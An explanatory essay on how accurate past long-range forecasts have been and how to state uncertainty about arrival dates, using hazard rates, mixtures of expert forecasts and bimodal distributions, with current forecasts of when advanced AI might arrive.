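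The probability scale was also too coarse. Forecasters could only choose multiples of 10% and were told to answer zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Of all their answers, 65% were zero. This rounding barely affects the Brier score. For an event with a 4% chance, an answer of 4% has an expected score of 0.0384 and an answer of zero has 0.04. But someone preparing for a catastrophe needs to know whether the chance is 4% or one in a million, and on this scale both would be recorded as zero.

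The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance. They concede that any predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Their results are still enough to refute the view that nobody can forecast politics decades ahead. They are weaker evidence about new technology, because nobody in the study had to forecast an invention. Nuclear weapons had existed for over 40 years, and several of the countries had known weapons programs.

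### Scores that improve with the horizon

Forecasting websites have much larger samples. Charles Dillon, writing for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, collected 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, where anyone can post a question, give a probability and later record what happened. The scores got better as the horizon grew:

| Time until the outcome | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
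|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The last column suggests that scores improved at longer horizons because the questions were easier, rather than because people forecast the distant future better than the coming months. It gives the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the stated probabilities *p*, which is low when the forecasts are close to 0 or 100%. Between the shortest and longest horizons, this average fell by 0.020 and the actual score fell by 0.022. So nearly all the improvement came with more extreme forecasts, and the extra confidence didn't lead to bigger mistakes, which is the pattern easier questions would produce.

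The average score can improve with distance even when every question gets harder to forecast. Suppose easy questions score 0.05 at one year and 0.10 at five, and hard questions score 0.20 and 0.25. If a fifth of the one-year questions are easy, their average is 0.17. If four-fifths of the five-year questions are easy, the average improves to 0.13. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Dillon thinks it is a very plausible explanation, and cites an earlier analysis by the blogger niplav as evidence that it happened on PredictionBook.

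Metaculus, a site with stricter rules for writing and settling questions, shows the more familiar pattern. On 798 questions, its users' combined forecast scored 0.151 with less than a year to go and about 0.17 with more. Neither site's trend measures the effect of the horizon alone, because people ask different questions about next month than about the next decade. A proper test would compare forecasts of the same events made at different lengths of time beforehand, as the 25-year study did.

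Dillon found another pattern on both sites: events happened less often than people expected, especially at long range. On PredictionBook, the correction that best fitted forecasts more than five years out was

corrected probability = 0.86*p* − 0.11,

so that a stated 60% becomes 41%. Under a year, 60% becomes 55%. Dillon treats these numbers as a rough guide to the direction of the error and doesn't recommend using them as a formula, because the corrected long-range forecasts still weren't well calibrated.

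Neglect of base rates could explain part of the long-range error. Most questions are about whether some specific thing will happen, and forecasters find it hard to give a vivid, plausible event only a 5% chance when it has ten years to occur. A forecaster with no information might also start from 50%, although only 29% of Metaculus questions had come out positive by late 2019. But Dillon doubts that this default explains the error, because PredictionBook users answered 50% proportionally less often at long range.

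Some of the gap could be an artefact of measuring the horizon up to the moment the question is settled. If a hundred events each have a 10% chance of happening in any given year, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will give each a 41% chance of happening within five years. About 34 will happen in the first four years, and if users record them promptly, those forecasts will count as short-range. That leaves 66 forecasts with a horizon of more than four years, and about seven of those events will happen. The forecaster will seem badly calibrated in this group because only about 10% of the events happened, although each was given a 41% chance.

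### Military technology for 2020

Armies have to make long-range technology forecasts because a major weapons system can take two decades to get from concept to first use. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about ground warfare around 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

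The average mark was 0.76, which is impressive for forecasts made so far ahead. Forecasts about sensing, communications, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. The lowest-scoring category was weapons that fire at visible targets, at 0.50.

The marking was generous. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in any technologically developed country had a qualified prototype, offered the system for sale or used it experimentally. Kott and Perconti excluded statements that were too vague to judge. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". This made the forecasts easier to mark, but nobody can check whether the forecasters were more confident about the forecasts that came true. The list also includes contradictory forecasts from different sources. One was that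 aircraft would carry lasers able to shoot down other aircraft, and another was that no laser weapons would be available on air or ground platforms.

A more serious problem is that the study covers only technologies that somebody predicted. A forecaster who named ten real weapons but missed the one that decided the next war would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this, and say that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as predicting one that never arrives. For a planner worried about transformative technology, missing one may well be worse.

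### Whether something happens, and when

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found much lower accuracy in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Kott and Perconti report the study's success rates as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14% for longer horizons. Of the nine features examined, only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

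The 14% and the 76% measure different things. The Army scientists asked whether a technology existed by 2020, so it made no difference if it had arrived in 2003. Fye and colleagues asked whether it arrived close to the predicted date. If the forecast has a horizon of *h* years, the actual date had to satisfy

|actual year − predicted year| ≤ 0.3*h*.

A ten-year forecast could be off by three years, and a 30-year forecast by nine, and still count as a success. Under this rule, a forecast fails if the event comes much too early or never comes.

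Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could establish the outcome for 435. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20, so the results did not show the decline that Fye and colleagues had found.

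The permitted error grows in proportion to the horizon, so a flat success rate suggests that errors measured in years were roughly two and a half times as large for events 25 years away as for events ten years away. Whether that counts as falling accuracy depends on the decision. A forecast that is eight years off is of little use to a planner who needs a response in place within two years of a technology's arrival.

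Both studies found that forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late. If that is right, routinely adding or subtracting a few years would not make long-range forecasts more accurate. But timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened, so this comparison omits some of the most overoptimistic forecasts.

Mullins also found that extrapolating numerical trends did best, at 48%, and consulting experts did badly, at 16%. That fits the technology cost data, where simple trends worked well. But the comparison is less reliable than it looks, because all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, which may have covered harder questions. Some of the report's forecasts were also strange. One was that by 1984 the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon that one person could carry, although the bazooka dated from 1942.

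Open Philanthropy was disappointed with the study it had paid for, and advises against drawing major conclusions from it. Mullins treated every statement as a prediction of when something would first happen, even though many weren't. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but it counted as a failure because the antennas were already in place by 1972. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5%. Most people would call that a decent forecast, but it also counted as a failure because the rate had reached 55% in 1985, too long before 1990 to count as a success.

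### The argument about futurists

Individual futurists attract more attention than these big samples, and their records are even more open to argument. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel judged fewer than half of them to be good and timely. Mullins could check 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book and counted 12 as successful.

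About 80% of the computing and communications forecasts were right, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright attributes this to computers already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so people could extrapolate. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than average, but said that their data didn't explain why. The military forecasts showed the same difference, so it is probably real, at least for the kinds of computing that people thought to predict.

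In 2022 Holden Karnofsky and Dan Luu disagreed about the records of famous futurists. Karnofsky thought the record of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein seemed fine. Luu reviewed a wider set of futurists, found that most of their predictions had failed, and objected to the favorable reading of Heinlein. Some of this disagreement is about what the predictions meant. Readers argue, for instance, over whether Heinlein was predicting space travel for the masses or only for a few. Anyone grading a 70-year-old essay has to settle dozens of such points while already knowing what happened.

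Futurists can avoid some of this by fixing dates and wording in advance. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, covering the years up to 2050. He began marking them a year later in *predictions scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), and promised to do so every year for 32 years, leaving the original text unedited. Brooks marks his own predictions, but readers can check his marking against the original text.

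### What old forecasts leave out

Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, concluded that past forecasting exercises can teach us very little about how accurate long-range forecasts are. The first obstacle was vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether this would include a machine that only did well on IQ tests, or one that beat people at chess. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so the forecast could be judged right or wrong depending on how strictly it is read.

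Even clear forecasts can become impossible to check. Some forecasts that Mullins examined were about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, and others used gross national product, a measure that has since fallen out of use. Researchers have to drop or reinterpret such cases. The 326 forecasts that Mullins judged clear enough to assess but couldn't verify are 43% of the total, and they may not have been as accurate as the rest.

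Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities. If half of someone's predictions came true, that is a good result if they were 50% confident in each one, but a terrible result if they were 90% confident. Verbal descriptions of likelihood are too ambiguous to replace numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US military told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Without numbers, nobody can measure calibration, the property that matters most to someone deciding how much to spend on a possibility.

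Most of the studies also lack a convincing baseline. A 76% success rate is hard to judge without knowing whether a casual newspaper reader in 1995 would have got 85% or 20%. Mullins found that the forecasts did better than random guesses, but Open Philanthropy doesn't find that comparison convincing. The comparison treats every forecast as a guess at a date, including statements such as "fusion power will not be a significant source of energy" in 2000, which don't predict when something will happen.

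Finally, the forecasters may not have been trying very hard to be accurate. Most of the old exercises had no plan to check the results, and the people who commissioned them seldom did so later. The records may therefore understate what careful forecasters with good incentives could do, although they may also overstate it if people mainly remember and republish the forecasts that came true.

### Forecasts of AI from 2022

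The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided most of these problems. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave numerical forecasts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with simple statistical rules.

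The forecasters badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

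These four surprises show that people with excellent records on short-range political questions can misjudge a fast-moving technology only three years ahead. They don't show that superforecasters are badly calibrated in general, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong. The Olympiad question was about the year, so the mistake there was about when it would happen and not necessarily about whether it would.

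The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. A general tendency to expect too much or too little of technology can't explain both these errors and the earlier ones.

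Forecasters did badly on AI, even though earlier studies found computing to be one of the easier fields to forecast. The way those studies counted successes may partly explain this. In the military study, a forecast that was too cautious still counted as correct, because the technology existed by the deadline. The tournament asked how far AI would get by a given date, so being too cautious hurt a forecaster's score as much as being too optimistic.

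Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both were far better than a sample of the educated public, but individually they didn't beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

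The organizers hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose views of the long-term risks deserve more trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute can score the next large group of questions in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

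## How to state uncertainty about an arrival date

The question about Bostrom has a single deadline, 2030, but someone planning for 2046 needs to know how likely a technology is to have arrived by each year up to then. The simplest way to calculate this starts from the hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet.

### From a yearly risk to a date

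Suppose the hazard rate is the same every year, and call it *h*. For the technology to be still missing after *T* years, it has to fail to arrive *T* times in a row, so

P(arrival within *T* years) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

A constant hazard rate of 3.5% a year gives a 3.5% chance of arrival within one year, 30% within ten, 51% within twenty and 83% within fifty. The median arrival date is about 19.5 years away, meaning the technology is as likely as not to arrive by then. A twenty-year forecast that ignores the technology therefore leaves out an event with about a 50% chance of happening in that period.

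Nobody can measure the hazard rate of an event that has never happened, and small differences in the rate greatly change a twenty-year forecast. At 2% a year, the chance of arrival within twenty years is 33%, and at 7% it is 77%. Yet after one year without arrival, both estimates still look reasonable.

If the hazard rate changes from year to year, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*_*T*).

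Adding up the yearly risks overstates the cumulative risk. At 3.5% a year, the sum is 70% after 20 years and passes 100% after 29. For example, the sum counts the risk in year 15 in full, although the technology may well have arrived before then.

The opposite mistake is to round 3.5% down to zero, which still gives zero after twenty years. Most forecasters in the 25-year study of nuclear weapons and borders made a milder version of this mistake.

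A third mistake, which is harder to spot, is to average the possible hazard rates before calculating the cumulative chance of arrival. Suppose the annual hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% or 6%. The average rate, 3.5%, gives a 51% chance of arrival within twenty years. Forecasters should instead calculate the chance for each rate, 18% and 71%, and then average the two, which gives about 45%.

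### Why the most likely year comes too early

With a constant hazard rate of 3.5% a year, the most likely year of arrival (the mode) is next year. It has a 3.5% chance, the year after has 3.4%, and each later year has a little less, because the technology might already have arrived. The median is 19.5 years away and the mean is 28.6 years away. Three people who hold the same view could therefore seem to disagree if one quoted the mode, another the median and the third the mean.

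The distribution is skewed, with a long tail into the future. Its 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, runs from 3 to 65 years. For any low and constant hazard rate, the far end is about 22 times as distant as the near end. Even the simplest possible model produces a very wide interval, so giving one is not a sign of muddled thinking.

Forecasts of AI have the same shape. The AI Futures Project, a research group, regularly publishes forecasts of when Automated Coder will arrive. This is its name for AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In August 2026, Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The 10% date is less than three years before the median, while the 90% date is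 more than forty years after it.

Quoting the mode of such a distribution can easily mislead readers. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Seven months later they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, describes a more recent distribution of Kokotajlo's for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo put only a 27% chance on such AI arriving by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

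Telling a story one step at a time can produce a date even earlier than the mode. Imagine a technology that needs ten steps, each of which takes one year with probability 60% and three years with probability 40%. A storyteller who picks the likelier duration for every step will predict arrival in ten years. But the chance that all ten steps take one year is only 0.6%, and the most likely total is 18 years.

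The mean arrival date depends heavily on the far tail of the distribution. Moving the last tenth of the probability from 50 years away to 500 years away adds 45 years to the mean but doesn't change the median. The median with a low and a high percentile is usually more informative than any single number.

### When the event may never come

A constant hazard rate makes arrival certain in the long run, but some technologies never arrive. One way to allow for this is to split the forecast in two:

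P(arrival by year *t*) = P(it ever arrives) × P(it arrives by *t*, if it ever does).

If the event might never happen, it has no mean arrival date. If the chance that it never happens is above 50%, it has no median arrival date either.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows why it matters to separate whether an event will happen from when it would happen. The institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen if it did, and the median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

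Reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the first answer, an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Multiplying this by the second answer, the chance of each date if that happens, gives a 20% chance by 2039, about a third by 2046, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with an even chance by the late 2050s. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same people. The remaining 20% covers several outcomes. AGI might arrive after 2100, never arrive, or exist while most of the panel still disagrees.

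### What to conclude when years pass

People often treat a year without the predicted event as a mark against the forecaster. How much it should change the forecast depends on what the hazard rate does over time:

| Hazard rate | Median wait at the start | Median wait after ten years without arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% every year | 19.5 years | 19.5 years |
| Either 1% or 6% every year, equally likely at first | 25 years | 33 years |
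| 1% in the first year, then one percentage point more each year | 11 years | 5 years |

In the first row, the forecaster learns nothing about the future from waiting. The median wait is always 19.5 years, so the median arrival date moves one year later every year. The probability of arrival by a fixed deadline still falls, from 51% to 49% after the first year without arrival, because less time is left.

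In the second row the hazard rate is constant, but the forecaster doesn't know whether it is 1% or 6%. Ten years without an arrival are more likely if it is 1%, so the probability that it is 6% drops from 50% to 37%. This lowers the estimated hazard rate, and the expected date moves later by more than ten years. That is a sensible update if the technology might be much harder to develop than it looked.

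The third row could describe a technology that depends on steadily improving inputs, such as computing power. If it hasn't arrived after ten years, the median arrival date slips from year 11 to year 15, but the median remaining wait falls from 11 years to about 5. A forecaster who gives up on the technology at that point does so when its arrival is becoming more likely.

These cases affect how harshly to judge old forecasts of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a finding, from limited data, that forecasters have tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked, and calls this a bias. It may be one, but if the hazard rate were a constant 3.5% a year, that answer would have been right each time.

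In Kokotajlo's distribution, the hazard rate rises and then falls. Ord reads it as a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. If the technology hasn't arrived before a term begins, the chance that it arrives during that term is 28%, then 49%, then 35%. That pattern makes sense for someone who thinks present methods are getting close to producing the technology, but who would start to suspect a missing ingredient, or a collapse in investment, if it hadn't arrived by 2033.

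The fact that something has not yet arrived can never, on its own, make its median arrival date earlier, yet many forecast dates for AI have become earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That shift must come from other evidence or from a change in who was forecasting. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* gives the second possibility as a reason to follow individual forecasters instead.

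Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*) and to November 2027 by August. Changing direction is a reasonably healthy sign, because a forecaster who can predict that the next revision will be earlier should make that revision now.

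### Ord's argument for a wide distribution

Ord argues that nearly everybody should hold a wide distribution for the arrival of transformative AI. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Informed people disagree a great deal about the date.
2. Nobody can reliably tell which of them is right.
3. Many of them are very uncertain themselves.
4. Therefore other people's distributions should be wide too.

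Ord illustrates the disagreement by contrasting Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

The second premise is that an onlooker who adopts a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that people whose estimates fall outside it understand the question better. Ord considers this unreasonable when those people are equally capable and well informed, and come from different fields with evidence that no one person is well placed to judge.

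The evidence for the third premise is quite strong. Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI soon, still gave a 10% chance to a date beyond 2050. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a lot. Forethought also reproduces a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected that year, all with 80% intervals at least 50 years wide.

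Ord suggests combining the experts' forecasts in a mixture, by weighting their probability distributions and adding them. If one expert gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2030 and another gives 10%, an equal mixture gives 45% and keeps both the early and the late possibilities. Averaging the experts' dates would lose this information. For example, the average of 2027 and 2045 is 2036, a year that neither expert might think especially likely.

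The width of a mixture comes from two sources:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts about AI. Only some of its questions were about arrival dates, but if the same split holds for those, pooling all the experts' forecasts gives twice the variance of a typical expert's own forecast and about 1.4 times the spread. Someone who copied one typical expert would already have a wide distribution, so the argument for a wide distribution doesn't depend much on how to treat disagreement.

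Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. This implies a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year for the first three years, 6% a year from then until 2038, and just under 2% a year after that.

### Current estimates

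The largest survey, which Grace and colleagues published in 2025, predates most of the recent progress because its respondents answered in 2023. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research and development was the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027.

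| Forecast | What has to happen | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | 80% interval from years to centuries |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercially available AI system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Middle half 2039 to 2065, on the same condition |
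| Ord, 2026 | AI could take over if it had the wrong goals, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord gives it, 2026 | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | End of 2028 | Not given |
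| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | 80% interval from January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 for every author | Not given |

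The forecasts also differ in what they assume. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* states this condition explicitly because the group had previously been unclear about it. A deliberate slowdown would therefore make these forecasts impossible to score. The Forecasting Research Institute attached no such condition, so its dates should already allow for slowdowns and for the time a panel of experts takes to agree.

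### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of the spread in the table comes only from differences in wording. Kokotajlo's dates range from 2027 to 2030 depending on the milestone, although part of that gap is there because he changed his mind during the year. The gap is largest in the survey of AI researchers, where two definitions produced dates 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that rephrasing a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

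One can identify disagreement about facts only by comparing forecasts that use the same threshold and conditions. The August forecasts for Automated Coder do, and the three forecasters also share a model, although each chooses their own settings. Their medians still differ by over two years. The late ends of their 80% intervals differ by forty years, mostly because Lifland and Halstead give more weight to the possibility that the model is missing something important.

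In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. These estimates were the biggest reason Lifland and colleagues revised their dates.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Naam, examines how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than forecasts based on benchmarks had implied. Naam concludes that those forecasts are badly misleading about both present ability and future growth.

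Both sets of findings could be correct. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't released comparable detail, while METR studied only Anthropic. AI could also speed up research a lot while still failing at long, messy projects. More data from inside the companies could settle much of this disagreement within a year or so, but not a dispute about what "AGI" means.

### Objections

Ord's second premise is the easiest to attack, because some people have better evidence than others. Staff at AI companies use new models before the public does. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying that progress was accelerating, and that METR's team was surprised to find that it was. The insiders seem to have been right about this, and outsiders who gave every opinion equal weight were too slow to react.

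Even with better knowledge of the current pace, a forecaster has to judge whether the acceleration will continue before estimating a date, and people who have seen the same evidence disagree about that. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepted METR's findings and still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Executives may also have commercial reasons to talk about early dates.

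Giving more weight to better-informed experts shifts a mixture of forecasts but doesn't necessarily narrow it. Someone who trusted Kokotajlo's August forecast three times as much as Lifland's would still have put about a 20% chance on Automated Coder arriving after April 2030. The mixture becomes narrow only if the more uncertain experts get almost no weight.

Unlike "nobody knows", a wide distribution such as "10% by 2029, 50% by 2038, 90% by 2126" is a specific forecast, provided that it also states the threshold for arrival. A minister who hears that AI might transform the world in 3 years or in 100 could still pick whichever date is convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A wide distribution doesn't justify that, because it assigns probability to the early dates as well as the late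 ones.

That commitment takes a very long time to check, however, so a better safeguard is to forecast the intermediate steps too. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as METR's estimates then implied. The group reported this and started looking for the fault in its model. So forecasters can have wide distributions for the final date and still be much too confident about the next three months, a mistake that shows up quickly if they forecast the intermediate steps.

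Another objection is that the thresholds for "arrival" might come close together rather than decades apart. Readers debated this in response to Ord. His examples of a transformative threshold include AI that could take over, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. One side argued that if AI had done the last two, it would also be doing research on AI algorithms perhaps 100 times faster than people do now. Ten years of ideas would then take about five weeks, and a training run of about a month could turn them into a vastly more capable system.

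The other side thought that AI could do most paid work and still be poor at the kind of thinking research requires, perhaps for years. Fast research could also use up the easier ideas and then stall until better chips arrived. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are closer to the first view. They expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

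Even if the thresholds fall close together, the date of the first remains uncertain. Suppose that date has a standard deviation of 15 years, and the gap to the next threshold is independent of it, with a standard deviation of 3 years. The second date then has a standard deviation of √(15² + 3²), or about 15.3 years, which is barely more than the first. But the length of the gap determines how much time is left to prepare once the first threshold is reached. A government that waits for mass unemployment before it prepares for AI that could take over might have several years left, or only a couple of months.

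## When a twenty-year outlook splits into separate futures

A technology with a constant hazard rate of 3.5% a year has about a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years. A growth forecast for 2046 therefore has to combine two cases, one where the technology has arrived and one where it hasn't, and the result may be two distinct futures or one very wide range.

### Combining the two cases

If *p* is the chance that the technology has arrived by the date in question, the probability of any outcome *x* is

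P(*x*) = *p* × P(*x* with the technology) + (1 − *p*) × P(*x* without it).

This is a mixture, like Ord's mixture of experts' forecasts, except that the weights are now the chances of arrival and non-arrival.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that economic growth follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each case. Without the technology, growth averages 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With it, growth averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

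| Horizon | Chance of arrival | Mean growth | 80% interval | Share of variance from not knowing which case holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5% | 2.3% | 0.7 to 3.5% | 66% |
| 20 years | 51% | 6.1% | 1.2 to 11.7% | 86% |

The mean of 6.1% is a poor guide to the twenty-year outlook, because growth has only about a 3% chance of being within one point of it. Most of the probability is near 2% or near 10%.

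The last column comes from splitting the variance into two parts. The two averages differ by 8 points, so not knowing which case holds contributes 0.51 × 0.49 × 8² = 16.0. The uncertainty that remains once the case is known contributes 0.51 × 2² + 0.49 × 1² = 2.5. The first part is 86% of the total.

An interval doesn't show whether an outlook is split or merely wide. A single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation has an 80% interval of 0.6% to 11.6%, almost identical to the mixture's. But it gives an 18% chance of growth within a point of the mean, about six times as much as the mixture does. A plan for 6% growth would be a reasonable compromise under the single curve, but under the mixture, growth would almost certainly not be close to 6%.

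Here, an outlook splits if its distribution has two separate peaks and both have enough probability to matter to a planner. The second condition is needed because even the one-year outlook has a second peak, at 10% growth, about 55 times lower than the main one. That peak is also why 66% of the one-year variance comes from not knowing which case holds. Variance gives heavy weight to outcomes far from the mean, so a high share doesn't prove that the outlook splits.

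When an outlook splits into separate futures, a small change in their probabilities can move the median much more than the mean. In this example, raising the chance of arrival from 45% to 55% moves the mean from 5.6% to 6.4%, but the median from 3.3% to 7.3%. Two forecasters who nearly agree about the technology could therefore publish very different median growth forecasts.

### How far apart the cases must be

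Combining two different groups often produces a distribution with only one peak. Statistics textbooks used to give human height as the standard example of a distribution with two peaks, one for women and one for men. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins checked this in *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (2002), using US survey data for people in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.9 and 2.75. The combined distribution has a single peak because the averages are only 5.2 inches apart, and two peaks would require a gap of about 6.1 inches.

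The exact condition is simplest for two equally likely normal distributions with the same standard deviation *σ*. Their combined distribution has two peaks if and only if their averages differ by more than 2*σ*. Schilling and colleagues give a short proof. A bell curve bends downward within *σ* of its average and upward everywhere else. If the averages are more than 2*σ* apart, the midpoint is more than *σ* from each, so both curves bend upward there and their sum has a dip. If the averages are closer, both curves bend downward at the midpoint, and their sum has its only peak there.

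When the standard deviations differ, as a rough rule, the averages must be at least about as far apart as the sum of the two standard deviations for two peaks to appear. Unequal weights can raise that threshold. With equal standard deviations and a 70:30 mixture, the gap has to be 1.36 times the sum. Just past the threshold, the dip between the peaks is too shallow to notice in practice. With equal weights and equal standard deviations, a gap of about 3*σ* produces a dip of 36%.

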